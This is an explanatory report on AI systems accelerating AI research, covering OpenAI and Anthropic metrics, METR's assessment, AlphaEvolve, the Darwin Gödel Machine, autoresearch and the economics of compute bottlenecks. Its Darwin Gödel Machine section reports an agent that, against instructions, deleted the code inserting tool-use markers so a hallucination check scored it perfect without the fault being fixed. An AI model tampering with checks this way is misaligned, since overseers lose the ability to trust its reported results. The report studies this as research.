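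OpenAI published these figures during a public argument about slowing AI development. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that at about the same time, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. In the September report, OpenAI says that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely, and that it will slow or stop development of systems it can't adequately safeguard.

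### Anthropic's account of AI building AI

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar division of labor. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. People still choose the goals. Anthropic finds that Claude can match or outperform skilled researchers at carrying out a well-specified experiment but lags well behind them at deciding what is worth doing.

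In one of Anthropic's examples, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs on a large cluster. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and direct access to the cluster, granted once for the whole investigation. Claude worked through the running jobs, changed one setting at a time, found the debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with the two or three days Anthropic would normally expect.

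In another case, Claude-powered agents researched whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 per hour of agent work. Anthropic doesn't say how much of that went to running the agents and how much to their experiments. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

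Both companies also publish success rates, but the figures don't show whose agents are better because the companies group tasks differently. In May, Claude succeeded at 76 percent of Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic counts a session as a success if another copy of Claude judges that the agent clearly did the job without needing correction. OpenAI's 35 percent is for tasks grouped by how long a person would need, and an open-ended problem might take an expert one hour or ten.

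In September, Anthropic began to publish more systematic figures. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much research AI leads, how well people oversee agents, and how the company allocates compute. Anthropic says it included compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). An outside inspector can more easily check how many chips a project used than how much of an idea came from an AI system.

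By Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by how long they would take people and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The Rundown AI describes an example in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

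### Whether the research itself is faster

Most of these figures measure activity, which can grow much faster than progress. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the 3.1 figure counts running time rather than discoveries or better models. An agent that spends eight hours repeating a failed approach adds a full workday to the total. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* likewise treats the number as a measure of how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

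OpenAI largely agrees. It expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest, because researchers will spend more of their time on the work that agents do worst, and that work will become the new bottleneck. It also says compute may become a more important limit as other obstacles shrink. The November report lists experiments and lines of code as outputs, but both are steps toward a better model, and a department can produce more of them without finishing that model sooner.

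OpenAI also has an interest in reporting success. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) observes that the company set and defined the goal, took the measurements and graded itself. The definition requires human direction and well-defined tasks, so a system can meet it while contributing little to decisions about what to study.

Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help colleagues with broken experiments. OpenAI reports that attendance fell during 2026 and that one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main technical-support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions. This suggests that agents removed a source of delay, though OpenAI doesn't estimate how much time that saved.

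In interviews for the November report, researchers criticized the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop," meaning careless machine-made work. They credited people with the ideas OpenAI sampled from the development of GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for the initial training of that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 percent of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. This strongly suggests that researchers value the agents, but it is weak evidence of how much faster teams work with them.

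Anthropic's activity figures have similar problems. Its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, a figure the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors, a job the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic presents them as work that otherwise wouldn't have happened, so they didn't shorten development of the next model by four years.

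Staff estimates are also uncertain. In March, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Claude as they would without any AI, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticized a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's own research had shown that people struggle to estimate such effects accurately.

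Tom's Hardware raises a different objection, that Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* doesn't separate the gains from AI assistance from the gains from more compute, more data and human research. If a company doubles both its chips and its use of agents in the same year, it can't attribute a better model to the agents merely because the model improved as their use increased.

METR tried to separate these causes during eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. Its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal records of compute, staffing, AI use and the performance of unreleased models. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

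The resulting study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), tracks an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

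This is much better evidence of faster progress than counts of code or agent hours because it measures the models that the research produced, but it is still far from certain. Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. The tests also overrepresent tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure.

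Unreleased models greatly affect the result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, whereas the internal ones point to a sustained acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that doubling overall progress would require researchers' labor to speed up perhaps tenfold, since testing ideas also takes compute. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

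METR studied Anthropic, so its estimate can't be transferred to OpenAI. However, both companies have published their models' pretraining loss, a measure that doesn't depend on agent activity. It shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Pachocki released OpenAI's record in November, and Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss has fallen at both companies, but it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the stage that OpenAI paused in July, and it doesn't show whether the improvement came from agents, people or more chips.

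## Three programs that improve AI by trial and error, and what they cost

The largest improvement loops run inside companies that publish little about individual experiments. Three smaller ones have public records detailed enough to trace a proposed change to its measured gain. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve rewrites algorithms, the Darwin Gödel Machine edits the scaffold of a coding agent, and Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch edits a short program that trains a small language model.

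### AlphaEvolve

To use AlphaEvolve, a person writes a working program, marks the parts that may change, and supplies an evaluation function that runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe this cycle:

1. A controller picks one earlier program to improve, and several others for inspiration, from a database.
2. It writes a prompt containing these programs, their scores and any background the user has supplied.
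3. A language model proposes an edit, giving the old lines and their replacements.
4. The controller applies the edit.
5. Evaluators run the new program, starting with small, easy tests so that poor versions drop out early.
6. The program and its scores go into the database.

The evaluation function, the unmarked code and the language models' weights stay fixed. In 2025 the models were Gemini 2.0 Flash, which produced many ideas quickly, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which produced fewer but better ones.

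One AlphaEvolve search sped up part of Gemini's own training. Large models spend much of their time multiplying matrices, and a small program called a kernel divides each multiplication into tiles that suit the chip. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing the tile size, scoring each version by the kernel's running time on real TPUs. Google used half of its collected matrix shapes for the search and the other half to check the result. The new rule made the kernel 23 percent faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $190 million at H100 rental prices, so saving 1 percent would be worth about $1.9 million. The search took days, compared with months for engineers.

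An early version of AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers. The rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle on machines that have run out of memory or processor time but not both. AlphaEvolve also removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit for a future TPU, but tools that Google uses later in the design process independently caught the same waste.

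AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method of this kind, from 1969, needed 49. AlphaEvolve reached the improved search program after 15 successive edits.

AlphaEvolve uses thousands of model samples per search, while its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions. The smaller number lets Google spend about 100 compute-hours testing each candidate. Testing a thousand candidates in full would take 100,000 compute-hours, or about $274,000 if each compute-hour were an hour on an H100 at $2.74. Most searches probably cost far less, because weak candidates fail the early tests and some mathematical scores take only seconds to compute.

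Novikov and colleagues also ran versions of AlphaEvolve with one part switched off, and plotted the scores against the share of the compute budget used. On the matrix problem, results got worse when AlphaEvolve:

- always started from the original program
- had no background information in its prompts
- could edit only one function
- could not revise its own instructions
- used a single small model

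The version that always started from the original program could have made all its attempts at once with enough chips, because they did not depend on each other. The full method did better because later edits built on earlier ones, but a chain of 15 edits takes time no matter how many chips are available.

Researchers outside Google have built their own versions of AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies AlphaEvolve to a wide range of mathematical problems, lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks and performs well with open-weight models. Tamulevičius, a Google engineer, announced that the company had opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in 2026.

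### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves programs that a user gives it. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that edits its own program. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a system that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests and keeps an archive of earlier versions to branch from.

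The agent began with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. A cycle went like this:

1. The program picked a parent from the archive.
2. OpenAI's o1 model read the log of a task the parent had failed and described one general improvement.
3. The parent made that change to its own code, producing a child.
4. The child attempted 10 coding tasks, to check that it still worked.
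5. If it passed, it attempted 50 more, and the most promising children attempted another 140.
6. Any child that could still edit code joined the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The weights of the language model stayed fixed, as did the tasks and the rules for choosing parents. Those rules favored agents with high scores and few working children:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + working children)

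An agent that solves 50 percent of the tasks and has nine working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. An agent that solves 20 percent and has no children gets a weight of 0.047, so the program is almost as likely to choose it.

The main run used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the language model and tested agents on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. It produced 80 new agents in about two weeks, two at a time, and cost about $22,000. The best agent solved 50 percent of the problems, up from 20 percent at the start. Among other changes, it could replace specific text in a file instead of overwriting the whole file, and it tried again if its answer was empty or changed only the test files.

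Testing took most of the money. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 60 SWE-bench tasks cost $350, or just under $6 each. Only 41 of the 80 new agents (51 percent) could still edit code. At these prices, testing all 80 agents on 10 tasks and those 41 on 50 more would cost about $16,600, or three-quarters of the total. The rest would have to cover the longer tests and the edits.

Zhang and colleagues then compared the full method with simpler versions. They also used a second benchmark, Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The scores below come from the task subsets used during the search.

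| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Always edit the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Original agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edit the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The archive mattered more than self-editing. When the original agent made every edit, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, so self-editing accounts for at most 11 of the 30 points gained in the full run. The two runs also had unequal budgets: the full run cost $22,000, and the run without self-editing cost about $10,000. More spending on the second run might have narrowed the gap, although its progress had leveled off early.

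Several later systems relax the limits of this design. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how productive all its descendants are, and Live-SWE-Agent, which improves its tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications.

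### Autoresearch

Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released autoresearch in March 2026. It is the simplest and cheapest of the three loops, and the only one that trains a model in every cycle. *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) divides the system into three files. The first is fixed, and it prepares the data and measures the results. The second contains the model and its training program, which the agent edits. The third contains the agent's instructions, which a person writes.

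In each cycle, the agent changes the training program, trains a new model for exactly five minutes, and keeps the change if the score improves. The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it has not seen in training. A lower score means the model predicts text better.

The public version runs on one Nvidia GPU and completes about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight. The fixed five-minute limit makes experiments on one machine comparable, but a change that improves results on an H100 may not do so on a slower chip, which completes less training in that time.

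*Karpathy's Autoresearch* (Bansal, 2026) reports that an early run made 110 changes to the code in 12 hours. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) describes a longer run, in which an agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. One GPU could finish at most 576 five-minute experiments in that time, so Karpathy must have used more machines or shorter runs. The project's records describe his setup as a private version of autoresearch.

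The computing was cheap. Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), paid about $73 for 3.04 hours on eight H100s, or $3 per chip-hour. At that price, 700 five-minute experiments on one chip each would cost $175. This excludes the fees for the agent's language model, which could easily exceed that amount.

Karpathy then applied the 20 changes to a model with 24 layers instead of 12. Training it to match GPT-2 on a combination of 22 tests took 1.80 hours on eight H100s, down 11 percent from 2.02, according to the *Leaderboard* for nanochat, the project that autoresearch comes from. That saves about $5 per training run, so the savings would cover the cost of the search's chip time after 33 runs.

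Other people soon adapted the method:

- Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, let it run overnight on a model for company data. Kahn reports a 19 percent gain after 37 experiments.
- Lütke also used a variant on Liquid, Shopify's software for building web pages from templates, and made it 53 percent faster, as Willison describes.
- *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) used it to build software that works out which verses of the Quran a person has recited. On data kept out of the search, the result was about ten times better than a system that engineers had refined for months, and it replaced that system.
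- *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) divided the work among several agents, which improved all three of the training programs they started from.

Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the older practice of searching automatically for good model designs and settings. He replied that the older methods were far weaker because they could not write arbitrary code, read research or learn from previous experiments. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) tested this and partly supports the critics. Of the approaches based purely on language models, only letting the model edit the code could compete with classical search, and it did not beat the best classical methods. The comparison covers choosing a limited number of settings, a problem where classical search works well, so it provides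 less evidence about changes that nobody has listed in advance.

### The effect of more cycles

The three loops differ enormously in how much each attempt costs.

| Loop | Attempts | Running time | Cost of one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Thousands per search | Days, for the Gemini kernel | Up to about 100 compute-hours |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 80 | About two weeks | $275 on average |
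| Autoresearch | 700 | Two days | About $0.25 in chip time |

In autoresearch, only 20 of the 700 experiments led to a lasting improvement. At that rate, 100 experiments would produce about three. Improvements probably come more often early in a run, since an agent is likely to find the easy ones first.

A second round of autoresearch cut the training time from 1.80 hours to 1.65, according to a guide by the software company Apidog. This 8 percent cut was smaller than the first round's 11 percent, which is consistent with gains getting harder to find, but two rounds are too few to establish a trend.

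*AutoResearch-RL* (2026) offers better evidence that long runs can keep producing improvements. Its system uses the same kind of loop but also trains the agent on the outcomes of its experiments, and results were still improving after a week's worth of computing. A week on one H100 costs about $460 at $2.74 an hour. The system also stops experiments that look unpromising, which made its search up to 2.4 times as efficient, so better judgment about what to stop can partly substitute for more chips.

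The Darwin Gödel Machine's progress was uneven. The line of agents that led to the best one included two that scored worse than their parents, at iterations 4 and 56. A run that ended at iteration 56 would have missed the best agent. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the agents would have kept improving after 80 iterations.

A better language model can also make each cycle more productive. In the comparison with classical search, a model with 0.8 billion parameters was too weak to edit training code usefully, while one with 27 billion could compete. The small model also wasted more of the machines' time, because about 19 percent of its experiments ran out of memory and failed, compared with 12 percent for the larger one and 3 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

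More cycles of trial and error do not necessarily produce deeper ideas. backlist's *NanoGPT-Bench* summarizes a test of Codex, Claude Code and autoresearch on a problem where people had made progress over several months. The agents recovered only 9.3 percent of that progress and mostly adjusted settings.

### Gains that carried over and gains that did not

A trial-and-error program improves whatever its score measures, so the best evidence of a real gain comes from tests not used in the search. AlphaEvolve's results at Google passed such tests. The kernel rule worked on matrix shapes outside the search, and the scheduling rule recovered computing resources in actual data centers.

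The Darwin Gödel Machine's record is more mixed. Its best SWE-bench agent did even better with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solving 59.5 percent of the tasks compared with the starting agent's 19 percent. That agent also scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about double the starting agent's 14.2 percent. But when the search was run on Polyglot itself, part of the gain came from scoring agents on the same tasks used in the search. The best Polyglot agent's score fell from 38.0 percent on those 50 tasks to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The starting agent's score hardly changed, so the measured improvement shrank by almost a third.

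The Polyglot agent, which was developed with OpenAI's o3-mini, also had little advantage over the starting agent when both ran on other language models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it scored 33.3 percent and the starting agent scored 32.0 percent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the difference was just as small. Zhang and colleagues treat these results as a sign that the improvements generalize, but a gap of about one percentage point is weak evidence for that. Most of the agent's changes may have made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that the other models did not share.

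The clearest failure came from a separate experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in the agent. When its prompt grew long, Claude sometimes made up tool results instead of using its tools. To detect this, the researchers inserted markers whenever the agent really used a tool, then checked whether Claude had copied the markers into its text. One agent got a perfect score without fixing the fault. It deleted the code that inserted the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the test could no longer detect the fault. Another agent honestly reduced the problem but scored lower, 1.67 out of 2.

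Such failures were more common when the system could see the checking code, so Zhang and colleagues hid it. In the main run, however, the o1 model that proposed improvements saw SWE-bench's private tests and could in principle have passed on hints. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits and found no sign that it had.

Chance can also produce false gains. Before the autoresearch changes, Karpathy trained the same 24-layer model seven times with identical settings. Its test scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268. Four runs met the target of 0.2565 and three missed it. An agent that ran each experiment once could easily keep a change that scored well only by luck. Validation bits per byte varies less, which is one reason autoresearch uses it.

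Useless changes can also pile up. The AI company Prime Intellect ran agents on a similar training contest, then removed the accumulated changes one at a time to see whether each still helped. Some were making the result worse. These checks took only about 5 percent of all runs.

The autoresearch changes carried over from 12 layers to 24, but both models are tiny. In January 2026, training the 24-layer model took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP is more than two million times larger. Some settings do not carry over even across a small increase in size. According to nanochat's notes, the batch size (the amount of text a model processes before each update) that was right for 12 layers was half of what a 26-layer model needed. Karpathy expects large developers to deal with this by having many agents tune small models and then testing the best ideas at increasingly large sizes. He called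 the remaining work "just engineering."

### Changes the budgets ruled out

Zhang and colleagues wanted their agent to be able to train its own language model as well as edit its scaffold, but they left this for later because of the computing and complexity involved. At the costs given in the first section, if each of the 80 attempts had included a small round of further training on a 70-billion-parameter model, at $800 a round, the training would have added roughly $64,000. If each had trained such a model from scratch, at $800,000, the training would have cost roughly $64 million. Running two of these training runs at a time, each on 1,024 H100s for 12 days, would have taken 480 days.

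They also kept the rules for choosing parents fixed because of their limited budget. The agent could in principle rewrite these rules, since they are ordinary code. But judging whether one set of rules is better than another takes many complete runs, each of which might cost $22,000. Later work on Hyperagents shows that some of this is possible.

AlphaEvolve can use expensive tests, but only ones that a computer can run and score. Novikov and colleagues exclude problems that need experiments by hand. Autoresearch cannot identify a change that slows learning in the first five minutes but improves results after a week. Karpathy could lengthen the runs, but at one hour each, the 700 experiments would take about 29 days on one chip and cost about $2,100.

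### Open-ended research

All three loops begin with a person choosing the problem and how to score solutions, which can be a large part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which goals and constraints would lead it to valid solutions. They often noticed a missing goal or constraint only when AlphaEvolve exploited the gap or got stuck.

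*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (August 2026) tested agents on research that has no ready-made score. In its method, called a shadow evaluation, an agent tries to answer the central question of a good research paper that has not yet been published, and to write its own paper. The researchers who wrote the original then grade the result. Because the original is unpublished, the agent cannot have seen the answer in its training data.

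The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute. They completed all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the research questions, and the researchers clearly rejected both of the agents' papers. Tests with a second model and a different scaffold produced the same failures.

This budget was many times the estimated chip cost of Karpathy's two-day run, so the failures were probably not due to a lack of machines. An agent trying to improve a fixed score learns from every experiment, even if it learns only that a change did not help, but one working on an open question has to decide which experiments would be informative and recognize when a whole approach is failing. Additional cycles help less if it does this badly.

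Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew the subject so well that they may have judged approaches unlike their own harshly. The study also predates the strongest models of November 2026, so it is good evidence of what agents could do last summer but weaker evidence of what they can do now.

### What uninterrupted access added

All three loops ran for days or weeks without a person approving each change. This was essential for autoresearch, because a supervisor would have had to respond 12 times an hour. The Darwin Gödel Machine needed about eight hours for each pair of new agents. If someone had approved one pair per working day, the two-week run would have taken eight weeks.

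Short experiments depend much less on having the same machine throughout. If a provider takes back the chip during a five-minute run, the agent loses at most five minutes of training. In *the era of (auto) research*, a July talk, Bakouch (2026) described agents that could submit jobs on their own, but only to idle machines, and a person who wanted a machine could take it and cancel the agent's job. The agents still set records on the training task.

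AlphaEvolve tests many candidates in parallel to keep its machines busy, but Novikov and colleagues warn that slow tests limit how many edits can build on each other. Extra chips therefore help most when they shorten each test.

Sometimes the agent, rather than a lack of computing power, stopped the work. Bakouch complained that Claude kept quitting after nine or ten hours because it had decided it could not improve the record further. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), which used a similar loop to develop models that other AI systems can interpret, dealt with this by instructing the agent to run until someone stopped it and not to ask whether it should continue.

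People supplied the computers and set the limits in every case. Google ran AlphaEvolve on its own machines and decided which results to use. Zhang and colleagues paid for their run with research grants and a donation, and confined the agents to isolated environments with strict time limits. Karpathy's instructions suggest turning off the coding agent's permission prompts so it can run commands without asking, but the user still provides the GPU and can switch it off.

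## Whether AI labor can make up for limited compute

AI agents give a developer more research labor, but testing their ideas still takes compute. If extra labor can make up for missing compute, a limit on compute slows self-improvement only a little. If it can't, whoever controls the compute can determine how fast self-improvement happens.

Much of the debate concerns a possible "software intelligence explosion," in which AI systems would improve AI software, the improved systems would do the next round of research faster, and progress would keep accelerating on the same chips. Running the AI researchers would take up some of those chips, and that share is already growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes a July report in which OpenAI said the share of its research compute spent running models for internal coding had grown 100-fold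 in six months.

### A formula for labor and compute

Economists often use this formula to describe how two inputs combine:

Y = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the amount of research done, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is the labor of people and AI systems. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labor. The exponent ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If wages rise 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimizing developer will use about σ percent more compute per worker.

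When σ is below 1, labor and compute are complements, so a shortage of one limits what the other can do. They are substitutes when σ is above 1. In the table, α is 0.5, compute stays at 1 and labor increases.

| Labor | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |
| Ceiling | 2 | None | None |

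With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, and ten units of labor give an output of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8. More labor shrinks the second term toward zero, so output approaches 1/0.5 = 2 but never passes it. Doubling the compute would double this ceiling. With σ = 2, ρ is 0.5, and ten units of labor give (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or about 4.3. In this case, adding labor raises output without limit. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^α × L^(1 − α), and output again has no ceiling but grows more slowly than at σ = 2.

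### What four developers' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wanted to do. The way that mix changed as prices changed then reveals σ:

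ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

H is the number of human employees, w is their pay and r is the price of compute. If pay doubles relative to the price of compute and the company responds by using four times as much compute per employee, σ is 2.

In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced the amount of compute with the number of experiments it could support at close to the size of the leading models. This allows for the possibility that improving larger models requires larger experiments. The two versions gave opposite answers about whether AI labor can make up for limited compute.

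| Data and method | σ, using the amount of compute | σ, using the number of leading-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

In the first version, labor and compute are strong substitutes. In the second, the main estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the lowest value the model allows. A value of zero would mean that extra labor adds nothing without more large experiments. Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but the 0.89 in the last row is below 1, where a ceiling exists. The case for substitutes therefore depends on both which version is right and how they calculate compute prices.

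The same history can support both answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a developer's staff grows tenfold, and its research compute and largest training run both grow a thousandfold. Compute per employee has risen a hundredfold in response to a tenfold price drop, which implies σ = 2. But each full-size experiment now takes a thousand times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs a hundred times as much relative to wages. The developer can run only as many of these experiments as before, or a tenth as many per employee. A hundredfold price rise has therefore cut experiments per employee only tenfold, which implies σ = 0.5.

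Small experiments would weaken the bottleneck if their results carried over reliably to large models. Whitfill and Wu include this as a multiplier. A developer that can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the full size can run a thousand times as many. A fixed multiplier does not change their estimate of σ, but if AI systems kept getting better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments, the number of useful experiments would rise without any new chips. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* also treats the transfer of improvements from small models to large ones as a crux of the debate.

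The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of leading-size experiments the same in every year and at every company. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, so its very close fit is partly automatic. A later Epoch AI estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, is very different, with final training runs taking only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Assuming the wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio were constant, but changes in the true ratio could badly distort the second estimate.

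The other inputs also involve guesswork. The staff counts include operations and product employees, and many of the pay figures come from job postings and salary websites. Companies may also have hired expensive researchers and bought more compute for the same reason, such as a promising new method, which would make it hard to isolate the effect of prices. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

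### When faster research keeps accelerating

Even if labor can replace compute, progress accelerates only if each improvement helps with the next one more than the search for new ideas gets harder. Whitfill and Wu write the rate of improvement as:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × Y^λ

A is the quality of the software and θ is a constant. The exponent φ measures how past progress affects the next discovery, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. Y comes from the first formula. AI labor in that formula grows in proportion to A because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers.

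If σ is below 1, Y has a ceiling, and explosive growth requires φ to be above 1. But if φ were above 1, a fixed number of human researchers could have set off the explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, the condition is φ + λ > 1, which they consider possible. If σ is exactly 1, the condition is φ + (1 − α)λ > 1.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the returns to research effort, which is λ/(1 − φ) in these symbols. A value above 1 means that progress accelerates once AI does all the work. If the returns stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, its pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

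The need for compute could reverse that result even without a hard ceiling. At σ = 1, the returns are multiplied by 1 − α, where α is compute's weight in the formula. With α = 0.5, the range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.6 to 0.95, which is below 1, so progress would eventually slow down. This assumes that better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers but not more experiments.

### Forethought's case for a weaker bottleneck

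Before Whitfill and Wu published their estimates, skeptics had to use figures from other industries. Epoch AI cited a σ of about 0.7 in American manufacturing. Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, calculates in its research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that this value would cap software progress at about six times its current pace. Estimates from across the economy give caps between 2 and 100 times the current pace. Forethought argues that most of these caps are too low for AI research.

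The economic estimates usually come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies by about a factor of two. A software explosion could increase labor a thousandfold or more, far outside that range. This is a good reason to distrust the estimates, but they could be wrong in either direction.

Forethought also argues that industries adapt. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers may have nothing for the extra workers to do, but over the years its owners can find methods that use more people and fewer machines. Long-run estimates of σ therefore tend to be closer to 1. Fast AI researchers might reorganize their work in days or weeks. A skeptic can reply that the researchers would still need compute to test whether the new ways of working produced better models.

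Another argument is that AI systems doing research may become smarter and faster as well as more numerous, while the formula only counts workers. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one. This is weak evidence, but Whitfill and Wu's study does have a gap here, because it treats all labor as equally good.

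Better software can also let the same chips run more experiments. If an algorithm needs half as much computing to reach the same result, they can run twice as many experiments of that kind. Skeptics reply that useful experiments have to grow along with the leading models. Forethought answers that training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the previous decade, which left room for fewer experiments near the leading size, yet software progress did not slow.

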